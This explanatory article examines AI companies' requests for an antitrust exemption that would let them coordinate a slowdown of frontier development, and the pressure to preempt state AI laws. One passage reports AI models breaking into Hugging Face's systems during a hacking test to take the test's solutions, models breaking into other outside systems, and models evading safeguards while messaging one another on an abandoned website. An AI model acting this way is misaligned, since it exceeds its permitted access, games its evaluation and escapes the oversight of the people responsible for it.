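# OpenAI's request for relief from competition law, and AI companies' pressure against state regulation

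## Antitrust law, state law and the companies involved

Antitrust law, which most of the world calls competition law, forbids companies from restraining competition, whether by agreeing with rivals or by abusing market power. In September 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked members of Congress whether rival developers of artificial intelligence could lawfully agree to slow down work on their most capable models. The request became part of a wider push for an antitrust exemption, a statute that would make such cooperation legal. AI companies have also been pressing Congress to override the laws that states are passing on AI.

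### Why the law distrusts agreements between rivals

In a competitive market, a company that raises its price or lets its product fall behind loses customers to rivals that don't. If the rivals agree to do the same, customers have no better alternative. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, therefore tells companies to set prices and other competitive terms on their own.

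The FTC calls agreements to limit supply "just as illegal as direct price fixing". Such agreements raise prices by creating a shortage. One of the FTC's examples is a group of oil importers who agreed to stop importing or selling lubricants in Puerto Rico. They were trying to make the legislature repeal an environmental fee on lubricants, and they warned of shortages and higher prices. The FTC challenged the agreement despite its political aim, alleging that it had no consumer benefit that could offset the harm.

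According to the Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* (2025), a primer for members of Congress, antitrust cases generally depend on whether the challenged conduct lets companies use market power in ways that reduce consumer welfare, total welfare or innovation. Other social and political goals have little influence on the outcome, which is one reason safety is an awkward justification under antitrust law.

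The central statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Its Section 1, reproduced in FindLaw's *Trusts, etc., in restraint of trade illegal; penalty*, outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade between the states or with foreign countries. According to the FTC, the Supreme Court decided long ago that this covers only unreasonable restraints. Read literally, it would also outlaw a partnership between two plumbers. Courts have two ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

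Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors are illegal whatever their purpose or effect. Fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up markets are the standard cases. Suppose the owners of all the gas stations in a town meet and settle on a common price. Once a plaintiff proves that they agreed, the owners cannot defend themselves by arguing that the price was fair or that they needed it to survive a price war.

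Companies accused of colluding can argue that they never agreed to anything. Prices at neighboring gas stations often rise together because crude oil has become more expensive, or because each station can see the others' posted prices. That is lawful, and so is matching a rival's discount. But an agreement doesn't have to be signed, and a court can infer one from conduct. The FTC warns that a company can raise concerns even by publicly announcing that it will raise prices if its rival does the same. It also lists research and development plans, along with prices, capacity and production quotas, among the topics that may draw scrutiny when competitors discuss them.

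Courts examine most agreements more fully, under the rule of reason. They look at how much market power the companies have and weigh the agreement's harms to competition against its benefits. For example, American real-estate brokers pool the homes they have for sale in shared databases called Multiple Listing Services. The FTC credits this cooperation between rivals with substantial benefits for home buyers and sellers. Yet it has also challenged several of these services over rules that kept the listings of cheaper, limited-service brokers off popular home-sale websites. An arrangement with a lawful main purpose can still include an unlawful rule, so the outcome depends on the facts of each case.

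A plaintiff has much less to prove under the per se rule. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that whether this rule applies to a coordinated slowdown may depend on the slowdown's design. A coordinated slowdown is an agreement between rival AI developers to delay or limit the training, testing or release of models.

### Who can sue

The Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice brings civil cases and is the only agency that can bring criminal ones. A violation of Section 1 is a felony. Corporations face fines of up to $100 million, or more if the gain or loss from the crime was very large, and individuals face fines of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors usually charge only clear and intentional violations such as price fixing. The FTC brings civil cases under the FTC Act, whose ban on "unfair methods of competition" covers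 everything that the Sherman Act forbids.

State attorneys general can sue in federal court on behalf of their residents. They can also enforce their own states' antitrust laws, which often prohibit more than federal law does, according to a guide from the Washington State Attorney General. Businesses and individuals can sue too, and they bring most antitrust cases, according to the FTC.

Private plaintiffs have a strong incentive to sue because the Clayton Act of 1914 entitles them to treble damages, or three times what the violation cost them. A customer overcharged by $20 would collect $60. Few people would go to court over that amount, but a class action can combine a million such claims, for a total of $60 million.

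The AI companies already face a suit of this kind, and their leaders' public statements were enough to prompt it, whatever its merits. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four people who pay for AI chatbots sued the four companies on September 18, 2026, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow their development of AI, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less. Most of the alleged coordination happened publicly on September 12, when the head of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and leaders of the other three companies responded favorably.

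No single official can promise a company that it won't be sued, because there are so many possible plaintiffs. If the Justice Department assured AI developers that it would not challenge a slowdown, a subscriber could still sue. So could the states, since, as Felstead points out, federal decisions about whom to pursue do not bind their attorneys general. This explains the interest in getting relief from Congress.

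### What Congress can change

Congress wrote the federal antitrust laws and can make exceptions to them, as it did for farmers in the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922. The act, reprinted in *Statutory Exemptions (Selected)*, lets farmers process and market their products together, provided their associations operate for the mutual benefit of the members. Insurers got an exemption in 1945. The Department of Justice, relying on a 2007 survey by the American Bar Association, put the number of such federal statutes at about 30, and argued for keeping government restraints on competition to a minimum. Some of the statutes take conduct out of antitrust law entirely, while others only narrow the law's reach or reduce the penalties, so an exemption's effect depends on its terms. People in the AI debate also speak of a "waiver" or a "safe harbor". Strictly speaking, a waiver is a decision not to apply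 a rule in a given case, and a safe harbor is a set of conditions that protects whoever meets them, but many speakers use both terms interchangeably with "exemption".

Congress can also override state law, which is called preemption. Under the Constitution, a valid federal statute prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can go further by barring states from regulating an entire subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating air fares. A preemption statute may replace state rules with federal ones or remove them without replacing them.

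The companies have asked Congress for both an antitrust exemption and preemption of state AI laws, and Congress could grant either without the other. An antitrust exemption would let companies make agreements that the law now forbids or might forbid. Preemption would remove duties imposed by state AI laws, such as a requirement that a developer publish its safety plans. A company exempt only from the federal antitrust statutes could still be sued under state antitrust laws, so a complete exemption would also have to preempt those laws.

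Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act in 1945 to let the states regulate insurance, according to Project DISCO, a website run by a technology trade association. The law gave insurers room to cooperate and left the states with the power to supervise them. AI companies also want room to cooperate, but they are asking Congress to reduce the states' powers, so any supervision would have to come mainly from the federal government.

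### The companies, their forum and the summer of 2026

Three companies appear throughout the dispute. OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini through its laboratory Google DeepMind, co-founded and chaired by Demis Hassabis. Federal district courts have found that Google unlawfully monopolized markets in online search and digital advertising, according to the Congressional Research Service. All three companies are frontier developers, meaning they build models at or near the most capable level yet reached. They sell rival subscriptions to much the same customers, so antitrust law treats a pact between them as a pact between competitors.

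They already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the three founded with Microsoft in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined later. Members' fees fund it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Officials of the member companies sit on its board, and its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) names OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs among them. The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year. It publishes guidance on safety practices, manages a research fund and gives members a channel for sharing information. Not all frontier developers belong to it. SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that makes Grok, was not among the six firms that the Forum represented at a congressional hearing in June 2026, and neither was any Chinese developer.

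To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it reviews the safety of its models and that the review could lead it to delay or suspend a release, according to the Forum's *Membership*. This requirement raises little antitrust concern because each member runs its own review and makes its own decision, and Section 1 applies only to agreements. Antitrust concerns arise when one company's delay is conditional on another's.

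There are also limits on what the members tell one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement they signed in March 2025 to exchange information about flaws in their models and safeguards, attempts to steal or tamper with the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The listed subjects do not include release dates or training schedules.

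It is hard to judge how much antitrust law limits these exchanges. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model to copy its abilities. Two months later the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that antitrust constraints had prevented even basic conversations in the industry about how to counter the practice, according to Legis1, a service that covers Congress. Both accounts could be true if the companies shared evidence of copying but avoided discussing a joint response. Still, Meserole was speaking for companies that stand to gain from looser rules. The Forum says it does not lobby, but at the same hearing Meserole argued for more information sharing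 between government and industry rather than new mandates.

The requests to Congress followed a summer of growing concern about AI models that hack and AI that speeds up AI research. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards deliberately off, in an environment that had no direct internet access. The models exploited an unknown flaw in the software that supplied the environment with code packages, reached a machine that was online, and then used stolen credentials and further flaws to take the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion and stopped it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced an AI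 Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure, citing the incident. Anthropic also disclosed that its own models had broken into outside systems during tests. In an essay that Felstead discusses, Anthropic's research institute considered "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic wrote that AI had not reached that point but was already accelerating its own development, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. On July 28 more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* asked Washington to create international tools for slowing development if AI began to advance beyond human control. On September 9 Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about new evidence that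 OpenAI's models had evaded their safeguards more widely than the company had disclosed. The evidence included nearly 20,000 messages that the models had posted to one another on an abandoned German website.

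## What OpenAI asked Congress for, and the answer it got

OpenAI asked members of Congress whether rival developers could coordinate a slowdown without violating antitrust law. *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) described the company on September 14 as "seeking clarity". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a much bigger request, in which AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic had asked for guidance and a narrow waiver. Clarity, guidance, a narrow waiver and a broad exemption would each give the companies something different, though the four requests often go by the same name.

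### Clarity, guidance, a waiver and an exemption

Suppose three developers want to agree not to train more capable models for the next six months. With clarity about competition law, they would know whether the agreement is legal, but they still couldn't make it if it isn't.

The agencies that enforce antitrust law would issue guidance on what they consider acceptable. They might, for example, approve of the developers sharing test results but warn them against setting dates for a pause. Guidance would help the developers avoid trouble with the federal government, but it wouldn't change the law, so a customer could still sue.

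A narrow waiver for safety talks would let the developers discuss dangers without risking liability for doing so. It might also protect the six-month pause, depending on its wording. A broad exemption like the one in Law360's report would protect the pause.

The request for guidance is the oldest. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quoted Anthropic asking regulators to explain what safety coordination current antitrust law permits. The paper appeared in November 2025, ten months before OpenAI went to Congress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the request for a waiver, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

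| Request | Who made it | To whom | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity on whether a coordinated slowdown is legal | OpenAI | Members of Congress | Press report: Abdullahi |
| Guidance on what current law permits | Anthropic | Regulators | Anthropic's own words, quoted by Felstead |
| Narrow waiver for safety talks | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | The US government | Press report naming him: AP |
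| Broad exemption covering a slowdown | "Artificial intelligence companies" | Congress and federal regulators | Press summary naming no company: Law360 |

The broad exemption is the only request not attributed to a named company. OpenAI may well have been among the companies Law360 meant, but the evidence that names OpenAI supports only the claim that it asked about legality. Senators were already talking about "exemptions" on September 15, one day after Abdullahi's report, so it would be a mistake to assume that a question about legality grew into a demand for an exemption over the autumn. It seems more likely that people merged several companies' requests and attributed them all to OpenAI, the largest.

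Asking Congress is an odd way to find out what the law means, since an individual senator's opinion that a slowdown is legal would protect nobody. But Congress can change the law, so a company that asks members of Congress about legality is probably also finding out whether they would be willing to legislate. OpenAI's question is therefore a plausible first step towards an exemption, though it doesn't show that OpenAI had asked for one.

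### Lehane's post of September 9

OpenAI had set out its policy publicly shortly before, on September 9, the same day that Senator Blumenthal wrote to Altman about models evading their safeguards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for two sets of rules, one from Congress and one from the industry.

He wrote that Congress should pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned, and that these should depend on how capable a model is. They would include common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, rules for reporting incidents, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. They would apply to the handful of well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems. In the meantime, OpenAI would keep supporting state legislation, including four bills in California.

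The industry's own rules would be voluntary, and OpenAI would work on them with other frontier laboratories "with or without government support". Lehane proposed to start with monitoring models for misalignment, meaning behavior that goes against what people intended or breaks the limits they set. He wrote that any industry-led standards would complement mandatory federal safeguards, not replace them.

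Lehane did not mention antitrust law anywhere in the post. He brought up competition mainly as something that federal rules should avoid weakening.

The omission makes sense for much of his program. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all adopt the same method of recording what their AI agents do and still compete on the quality and price of their models. Sharing that method need not restrict how fast any company builds its next model.

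But Lehane also called for "shared standards, including regarding when development should slow or stop". It matters who sets those standards. If Congress required every developer by law to stop training at a certain level of danger, developers could comply without any agreement with their rivals. They would be making the kind of agreement that OpenAI asked Congress about if they instead agreed among themselves to stop at that level.

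Lehane wanted governments to establish "shared safety bars", but he also wanted to consider every option, including what companies could build outside government right away. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the employees who petitioned Washington in July had leaned towards the governmental route. Companies can write a monitoring standard without government support, but they can't give themselves permission to restrain competition. A voluntary pact to slow down may therefore be the only part of Lehane's program for which OpenAI needed Congress to act first.

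OpenAI also made promises about its own conduct. Lehane wrote that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, as it had done before. He added that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* called the statement on self-improvement careful by the industry's standards, but "still a commitment to nobody". Neither promise raises the antitrust problem as long as OpenAI decides alone, but nobody outside the company can enforce them.

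The Next Web was skeptical of the federal proposals too. It argued that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. That objection is partly right. Lehane would exempt startups and researchers far from the frontier, so the burden would fall mostly on companies trying to catch up with the leaders. The Next Web also listed mandatory alignment evaluations before deployment among the rules OpenAI wanted from Congress, but the post describes that evaluation as a step OpenAI had introduced for its own model, Astra, before using it more widely inside the company.

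### The approach to Congress and the two chief executives

News of OpenAI's approach to Congress was circulating by September 11, two days after Lehane's post. OpenAI had therefore raised the legal question before Amodei made his public appeal in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the essay as an argument for slowing AI development, with a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Amodei warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom" and increase the risk of serious harm. Karpf, a critic of the technology industry's manifestos, agreed with Amodei about the race but objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly on the advice of a man whose company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

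Amodei was urging the AI industry to slow down together, but the waiver he sought was narrower. As AP described it, he wanted the government's permission for talks about safety. Such talks could be useful even without an agreement. For example, developers might compare the warning signs they had seen in their models, and each could then decide for itself whether to delay a release. But if the waiver covered only talks, the companies might need further legal protection before they could make commitments to one another.

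On September 14, Altman said he would slow OpenAI's work without waiting for Congress, according to *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026), which also quotes him as writing that "pacing is not stopping". In AP's account, Altman said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver.

Altman's statement did not necessarily contradict his company's request to Congress. A company can slow down on its own without an agreement, and Lehane had already said that OpenAI would do so when it judged the risk unacceptable. The legal question is what OpenAI could promise its rivals and ask of them in return. But Altman's position does make the case for relief less urgent than it might sound. If OpenAI can pursue its safety work and slow its own development under current law, it needs an exemption only for the additional safety a joint commitment would bring.

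### The replies from Congress and the administration

Some senators favored an antitrust exemption well before OpenAI asked Congress about one. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy legislation earlier in the year. The CATS Act, a separate bill from July, would also create an exemption for AI security.

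It also had opponents. *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reports that two Senate Republicans spoke out on September 15 on exemptions that would help AI companies hold safety discussions. The title suggests that the blog read their reaction as a rebuke, but a reposted story on a financial blog is weak evidence of the senators' exact positions. Nor did the two senators speak for Congress, which in September had neither passed nor rejected a bill on OpenAI's request.

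Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the FTC, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that asked Washington for more safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree to limit development. His view matters most for the request for guidance, which the FTC could grant without Congress. He seems unlikely to offer generous terms to companies whose motives he suspects.

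Ferguson's suspicion has some merit. If the companies expect Congress to impose limits on all of them, they have less need for permission to agree on limits among themselves. An exemption would be most useful to them if regulation never came, and the companies would then choose the limits.

But a company could ask for both in good faith. Congress can take years to pass a law, and a company that believed the danger was close might want permission to cooperate in the meantime. Lehane made roughly this argument for voluntary standards when he called them an immediate step. Offering a company an exemption that expired once federal rules took effect would be one way to test its sincerity. Ferguson was also judging the companies as a group, though they had not all asked for the same thing. Amodei's request for a waiver for talks is much easier to reconcile with a sincere wish for regulation than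 a request for broad immunity would be.

The harshest reply was to call the exemption bid "moat-digging". In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors, so the charge was that the companies were using safety as a cover for shutting out rivals. Law360's headline attributed the phrase to the Trump administration, not to a named official. Law360's article numbers suggest that this report followed the one on Ferguson, so the administration's language may have hardened over the autumn.

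The phrase expressed a view of the companies' motives, not necessarily a policy. It did not settle whether the Justice Department would sue over a slowdown, and it could not stop Congress from passing an exemption, although a hostile president could veto one. It probably mattered more for the companies' approach to federal regulators, because agencies have little reason to offer assurances under an administration that regards the bid as an attack on competition.

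By October, opponents outside government were describing the request in similar terms. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the demand for an antitrust exemption a ruse. But they also proposed a way to structure talks about AI safety until Washington provided real leadership, which allowed for the sort of conversation Amodei wanted.

### The position in early December

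At the start of December 2026, Congress had still not passed an exemption from competition law, and the administration's public comments had given the companies little reason to expect help from the agencies.

Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement, along with four other rules, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". Parekh (2026) reported in the technology newsletter *AI* on December 3 that Anthropic was already applying a 14-day version of the limit internally.

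A speed limit set by law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because each developer would answer to the government for its own compliance and wouldn't have to promise its rivals anything. Anthropic's internal version avoids the problem too, but Anthropic can't be sure that others will do the same. A federal statute would bind only the developers it covers. An exemption could therefore still help companies that wanted to go further than the statute required, or to begin before it took effect.

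Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections and would take control in January. Bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress expire, so supporters of the CATS Act had a few weeks left to pass it. After that, they would have to reintroduce it and persuade new committee chairs to take it up.

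## The argument that rivals must be allowed to slow down together

The AI companies and their supporters give much the same reason for wanting relief from antitrust law. Set out as premises, it runs:

1. Competition makes developers spend less time on safety than they otherwise would.
2. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and does little to reduce the danger.
3. A slowdown by all the leading developers together would therefore be safer than a race.
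4. Fear of antitrust law prevents them from agreeing to one.

The companies may be failing to cooperate for reasons unrelated to competition law, so someone could accept all of these claims about the race and still oppose an exemption.

### What racing does to safety

Some of the evidence comes from people who left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Another safety researcher resigned a few months later and said that even a responsible laboratory has to speed up when others can cut corners to catch up. OpenAI itself says in its charter that it is concerned about a race late in AI development "without time for adequate safety precautions".

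Competition can also push companies toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Customers have reasons to prefer a model that behaves reliably. But a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the company responsible, so the market rewards preventing one much less than it rewards building a more capable model.

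### The race as a game

In 2019, Amanda Askell and colleagues, whom Felstead quotes, described the race as a collective action problem, in which every developer would be better off if all cooperated but each believes it does better by defecting. Whether this description is true depends on the payoffs, as a simple game with invented numbers can show.

Suppose companies A and B are the only developers, and each must either race or slow down. If they choose the same pace, each earns 50. If only one races, it wins most of the customers and earns 80, which leaves 20 for the other. The chance of a disaster is 5% if both slow down, 15% if one races and 20% if both race. A disaster costs each company 100, whichever causes it. If both slow down, for example, each has an expected payoff of 50 minus 5% of 100, or 45. The table lists A's payoff first.

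| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 45, 45 | 5, 65 |
| **A races** | 65, 5 | 30, 30 |

If B slows down, A gets 65 by racing and 45 by slowing. If B races, A gets 30 by racing and 5 by slowing. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 30 each, when they could have had 45 each by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to slow down won't solve it, because each does best by breaking the promise while the other keeps it. They would need penalties, or some other way to make the promise binding.

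The result changes if the companies would lose more in a disaster. The next table gives one company's payoffs for three sizes of that loss, with everything else unchanged.

| Cost of a disaster to each company | Both slow down | It races alone | It slows alone | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45 | 65 | 5 | 30 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 500 | 25 | 5 | −55 | −50 | Do whatever the rival does |
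| 1,000 | 0 | −70 | −130 | −150 | Slow down, whatever the rival does |

When a disaster costs 500, each company will slow down if it is confident that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the companies need a way to check on each other more than they need penalties. When a disaster costs 1,000, each company slows down whatever the other does. With these numbers, the situation stops being a prisoner's dilemma once a disaster costs more than 300, and slowing down alone becomes worthwhile above 600.

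Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. A company in an assurance game would behave this way, whereas one in a prisoner's dilemma would use its rivals' slowdown to pull ahead. But the statement is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do, because the company risks little by making it while nobody has a way to verify a slowdown.

A third developer that stays out of the agreement could make slowing down pointless. Suppose it takes so many customers that A and B earn only 30 each when both slow down, and its racing keeps the chance of a disaster at 15%. If a disaster still costs each of them 100, A and B would get 15 each from slowing together and 30 each from racing, so they would have no reason to want an agreement even if it were legal.

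Real developers also face the choice again with every new model. In the first table, A gains 20 by racing while B holds back, but it loses 15 in every later round once B responds by racing too. After two such rounds, A is worse off than if it had held back. Two patient companies might therefore both hold back without signing an agreement, if each can see what the other is doing and one round of racing doesn't produce a permanent lead.

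Price fixing is also a prisoner's dilemma. Two gas stations would both earn more by charging high prices, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Antitrust law deliberately keeps them in that position because their customers benefit from the lower prices. Showing that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma is therefore not enough to justify letting them coordinate. The case for a joint slowdown has to rest on the harm a disaster would do to everyone else, which the payoffs above leave out.

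### What a pause would require

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay dated June 4, 2026, lists the requirements for a meaningful pause. Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop under the same conditions. Each would need to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

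Anthropic considers verification especially hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the computing equipment it needs has many other uses. A developer that secretly continued while the rest paused could take the lead. Governments have built verification systems for arms treaties, but Anthropic notes that these took decades.

The essay never mentions antitrust law, which counts against the claim that the law is what prevents a slowdown. Felstead argues that the legal difficulty comes before any of these design questions. He also points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. He is right that a serious pact would be legally riskier than a vague one, but an American exemption would remove only one of several obstacles. It would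 not provide a method of verification or bring in a Chinese laboratory.

Anthropic says that a pause by one laboratory is "achievable immediately" but accomplishes much less, because it would mainly change who is in front. Felstead supports this with the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked all laboratories to pause training for six months. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow, though the result would have been the same if none had wanted to pause.

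Laboratories also have options between racing and stopping completely. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard does not favor a slowdown and was challenging Anthropic to act on its stated concern. A rival could use the leader's model to build a better one, so he was wrong to argue that the frontier would by definition stop advancing. His proposal would still slow the leader's own research, and the leader could adopt it without anyone's permission.

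### Evidence that the law deters cooperation

On the day Anthropic published its essay, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum testified under oath to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity. He said the Forum had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify adversarial distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its outputs. "We have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he added (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

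The companies had therefore discussed detection cautiously and avoided a joint response. This is consistent with Bloomberg's April report, which, according to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), also described them as unsure what they could lawfully share.

Meserole thought the silence was harmful. He said that the lead of American models over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to about 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. The information needed to counter distillation is scattered across many companies. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) made a modest request for clear guidance on what security information companies can share under existing antitrust and export-control law.

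Distillation lets competitors copy a model's abilities and sell similar ones without paying to develop them, so AI companies have a commercial reason to fight it together. That makes it a good test of whether the law deters cooperation. If the companies still won't discuss a joint response, lack of interest is unlikely to be the reason. Their caution over distillation shows that legal fear can stop cooperation they want, but it doesn't show that they want a slowdown, which would delay the products they hope to sell.

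The evidence about in-house lawyers is less direct. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that employees of some leading developers, speaking off the record, often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more. Legal review takes time, and a busy researcher may drop an idea rather than wait. The article also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that "risk-averse in-house legal teams" would be unlikely to allow much contact between ordinary employees of rival companies.

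It is believable that fear of antitrust suits discourages AI companies from working together on safety. A general counsel has to consider years of litigation, treble damages and state attorneys general, while the benefits of better safety research go mostly to the public. In cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that some companies hesitated to share information about threats because their lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust concerns. The agencies replied that antitrust law was no obstacle to legitimate sharing, which suggests that companies' lawyers can be more cautious than the enforcers. Congress wrote protection for such sharing into law the following year.

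OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 joint evaluation is harder to interpret. The companies called the pilot exercise the first of its kind, but they tested only models already available to the public. Felstead suggested that they left out unreleased models "potentially" because they feared regulators. This is conjecture, and an obvious alternative is that they were protecting trade secrets. An unreleased model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and few companies would give one to their closest competitor even if no antitrust law existed. ICLE later cited the exercise as an illustration of the harm from legal uncertainty, but its source was Felstead's article, so ICLE's citation adds no new evidence.

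### Cooperation without an exemption

The evaluation also shows that two direct rivals could work together on safety under existing law. The Frontier Model Forum is another example of such cooperation, and by June 2026 it had allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations.

AI companies cooperated more after legal uncertainty increased, which weakens the claim that this uncertainty is the main obstacle. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies less sure what was allowed. The Forum's members signed their information-sharing agreement three months later, the joint evaluation followed in 2025, and the work on detecting distillation had become public by April 2026. The uncertainty did not prevent this cooperation, although growing alarm about the models may have outweighed the legal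 worry, and companies might have cooperated even more had the guidelines survived.

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that within a day of Amodei's appeal in September 2026, Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Anthropic had offered them office space, company equipment and permission to publish their findings. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption and that it was writing safety cases before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. On September 15, Chris Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

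OpenAI can give evaluators access and write safety cases without its rivals' agreement. It also worked with two rivals for weeks, which is more telling because the company evidently did not see the lack of an exemption as a reason to avoid talking to them.

The subscribers' lawsuit, filed three days after Lehane's confirmation, gave the companies' lawyers a better reason to worry. As Stan describes the complaint, the subscribers argue that requesting a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. However a court rules, a cautious lawyer could conclude that even asking whether a slowdown is legal gives plaintiffs evidence.

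That is a private suit, however, and it concerns the alleged slowdown. No government enforcer appears ever to have challenged cooperation on AI safety. Neither Just Security nor Felstead's two 2026 articles cite such a case, though one would have strengthened their argument considerably. Enforcers may not want to bring such cases, or the companies may have been too careful to give them grounds for one.

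### Fear or unwillingness

Just Security considers fear of antitrust law a central reason the leading AI companies limit their cooperation, but concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. A company that doesn't want to share its methods or delay its next model can say that its lawyers won't allow it. This excuse is convenient because outsiders can't check it and it shifts the blame to the government.

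Most of the people describing the fear also have an interest in the remedy. Meserole runs a body that the companies fund. The Just Security article discloses that its authors' institute provided input on the CATS Act and supports it. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was already preparing to sell shares to the public when it called in June for the option of an industry-wide pause. These interests don't make their accounts false, and people inside the companies are the most likely to know what the lawyers said. But they are a reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on these people's word.

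Internal records would be the best evidence. If a researcher proposed a specific joint test and a lawyer stopped it, there should be an email or a memo refusing permission. The lawsuit might reveal some of these records, although companies can usually withhold legal advice from the other side.

If only the law were stopping the companies, they could also show Congress a draft of the agreement they want to sign, including what would trigger a pause, how compliance would be verified and how the pause would end. In June, Anthropic described all three as open problems in its essay. If they remain unsolved, the law is not the only obstacle to an agreement.

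Constantin reported in September that nobody had asked the European Union for clearance, and that the EU had stopped granting individual exemptions from its competition rules in 2004. Developers that sell in Europe would have to consider those rules before joining a pact. A company seriously planning one would probably have raised the problem with the EU too, though it might reasonably have started with the US government.

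The clearest test of whether legal fear keeps the companies from slowing down would be for Congress to pass the CATS Act, which covers both joint action against distillation and coordinated delays. If the companies then fought distillation together and also agreed to delay dangerous models, legal fear would seem to have been the main obstacle to both. If they acted only against distillation, the law would no longer explain why they weren't slowing down.

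## Would an agreement to slow AI development be illegal?

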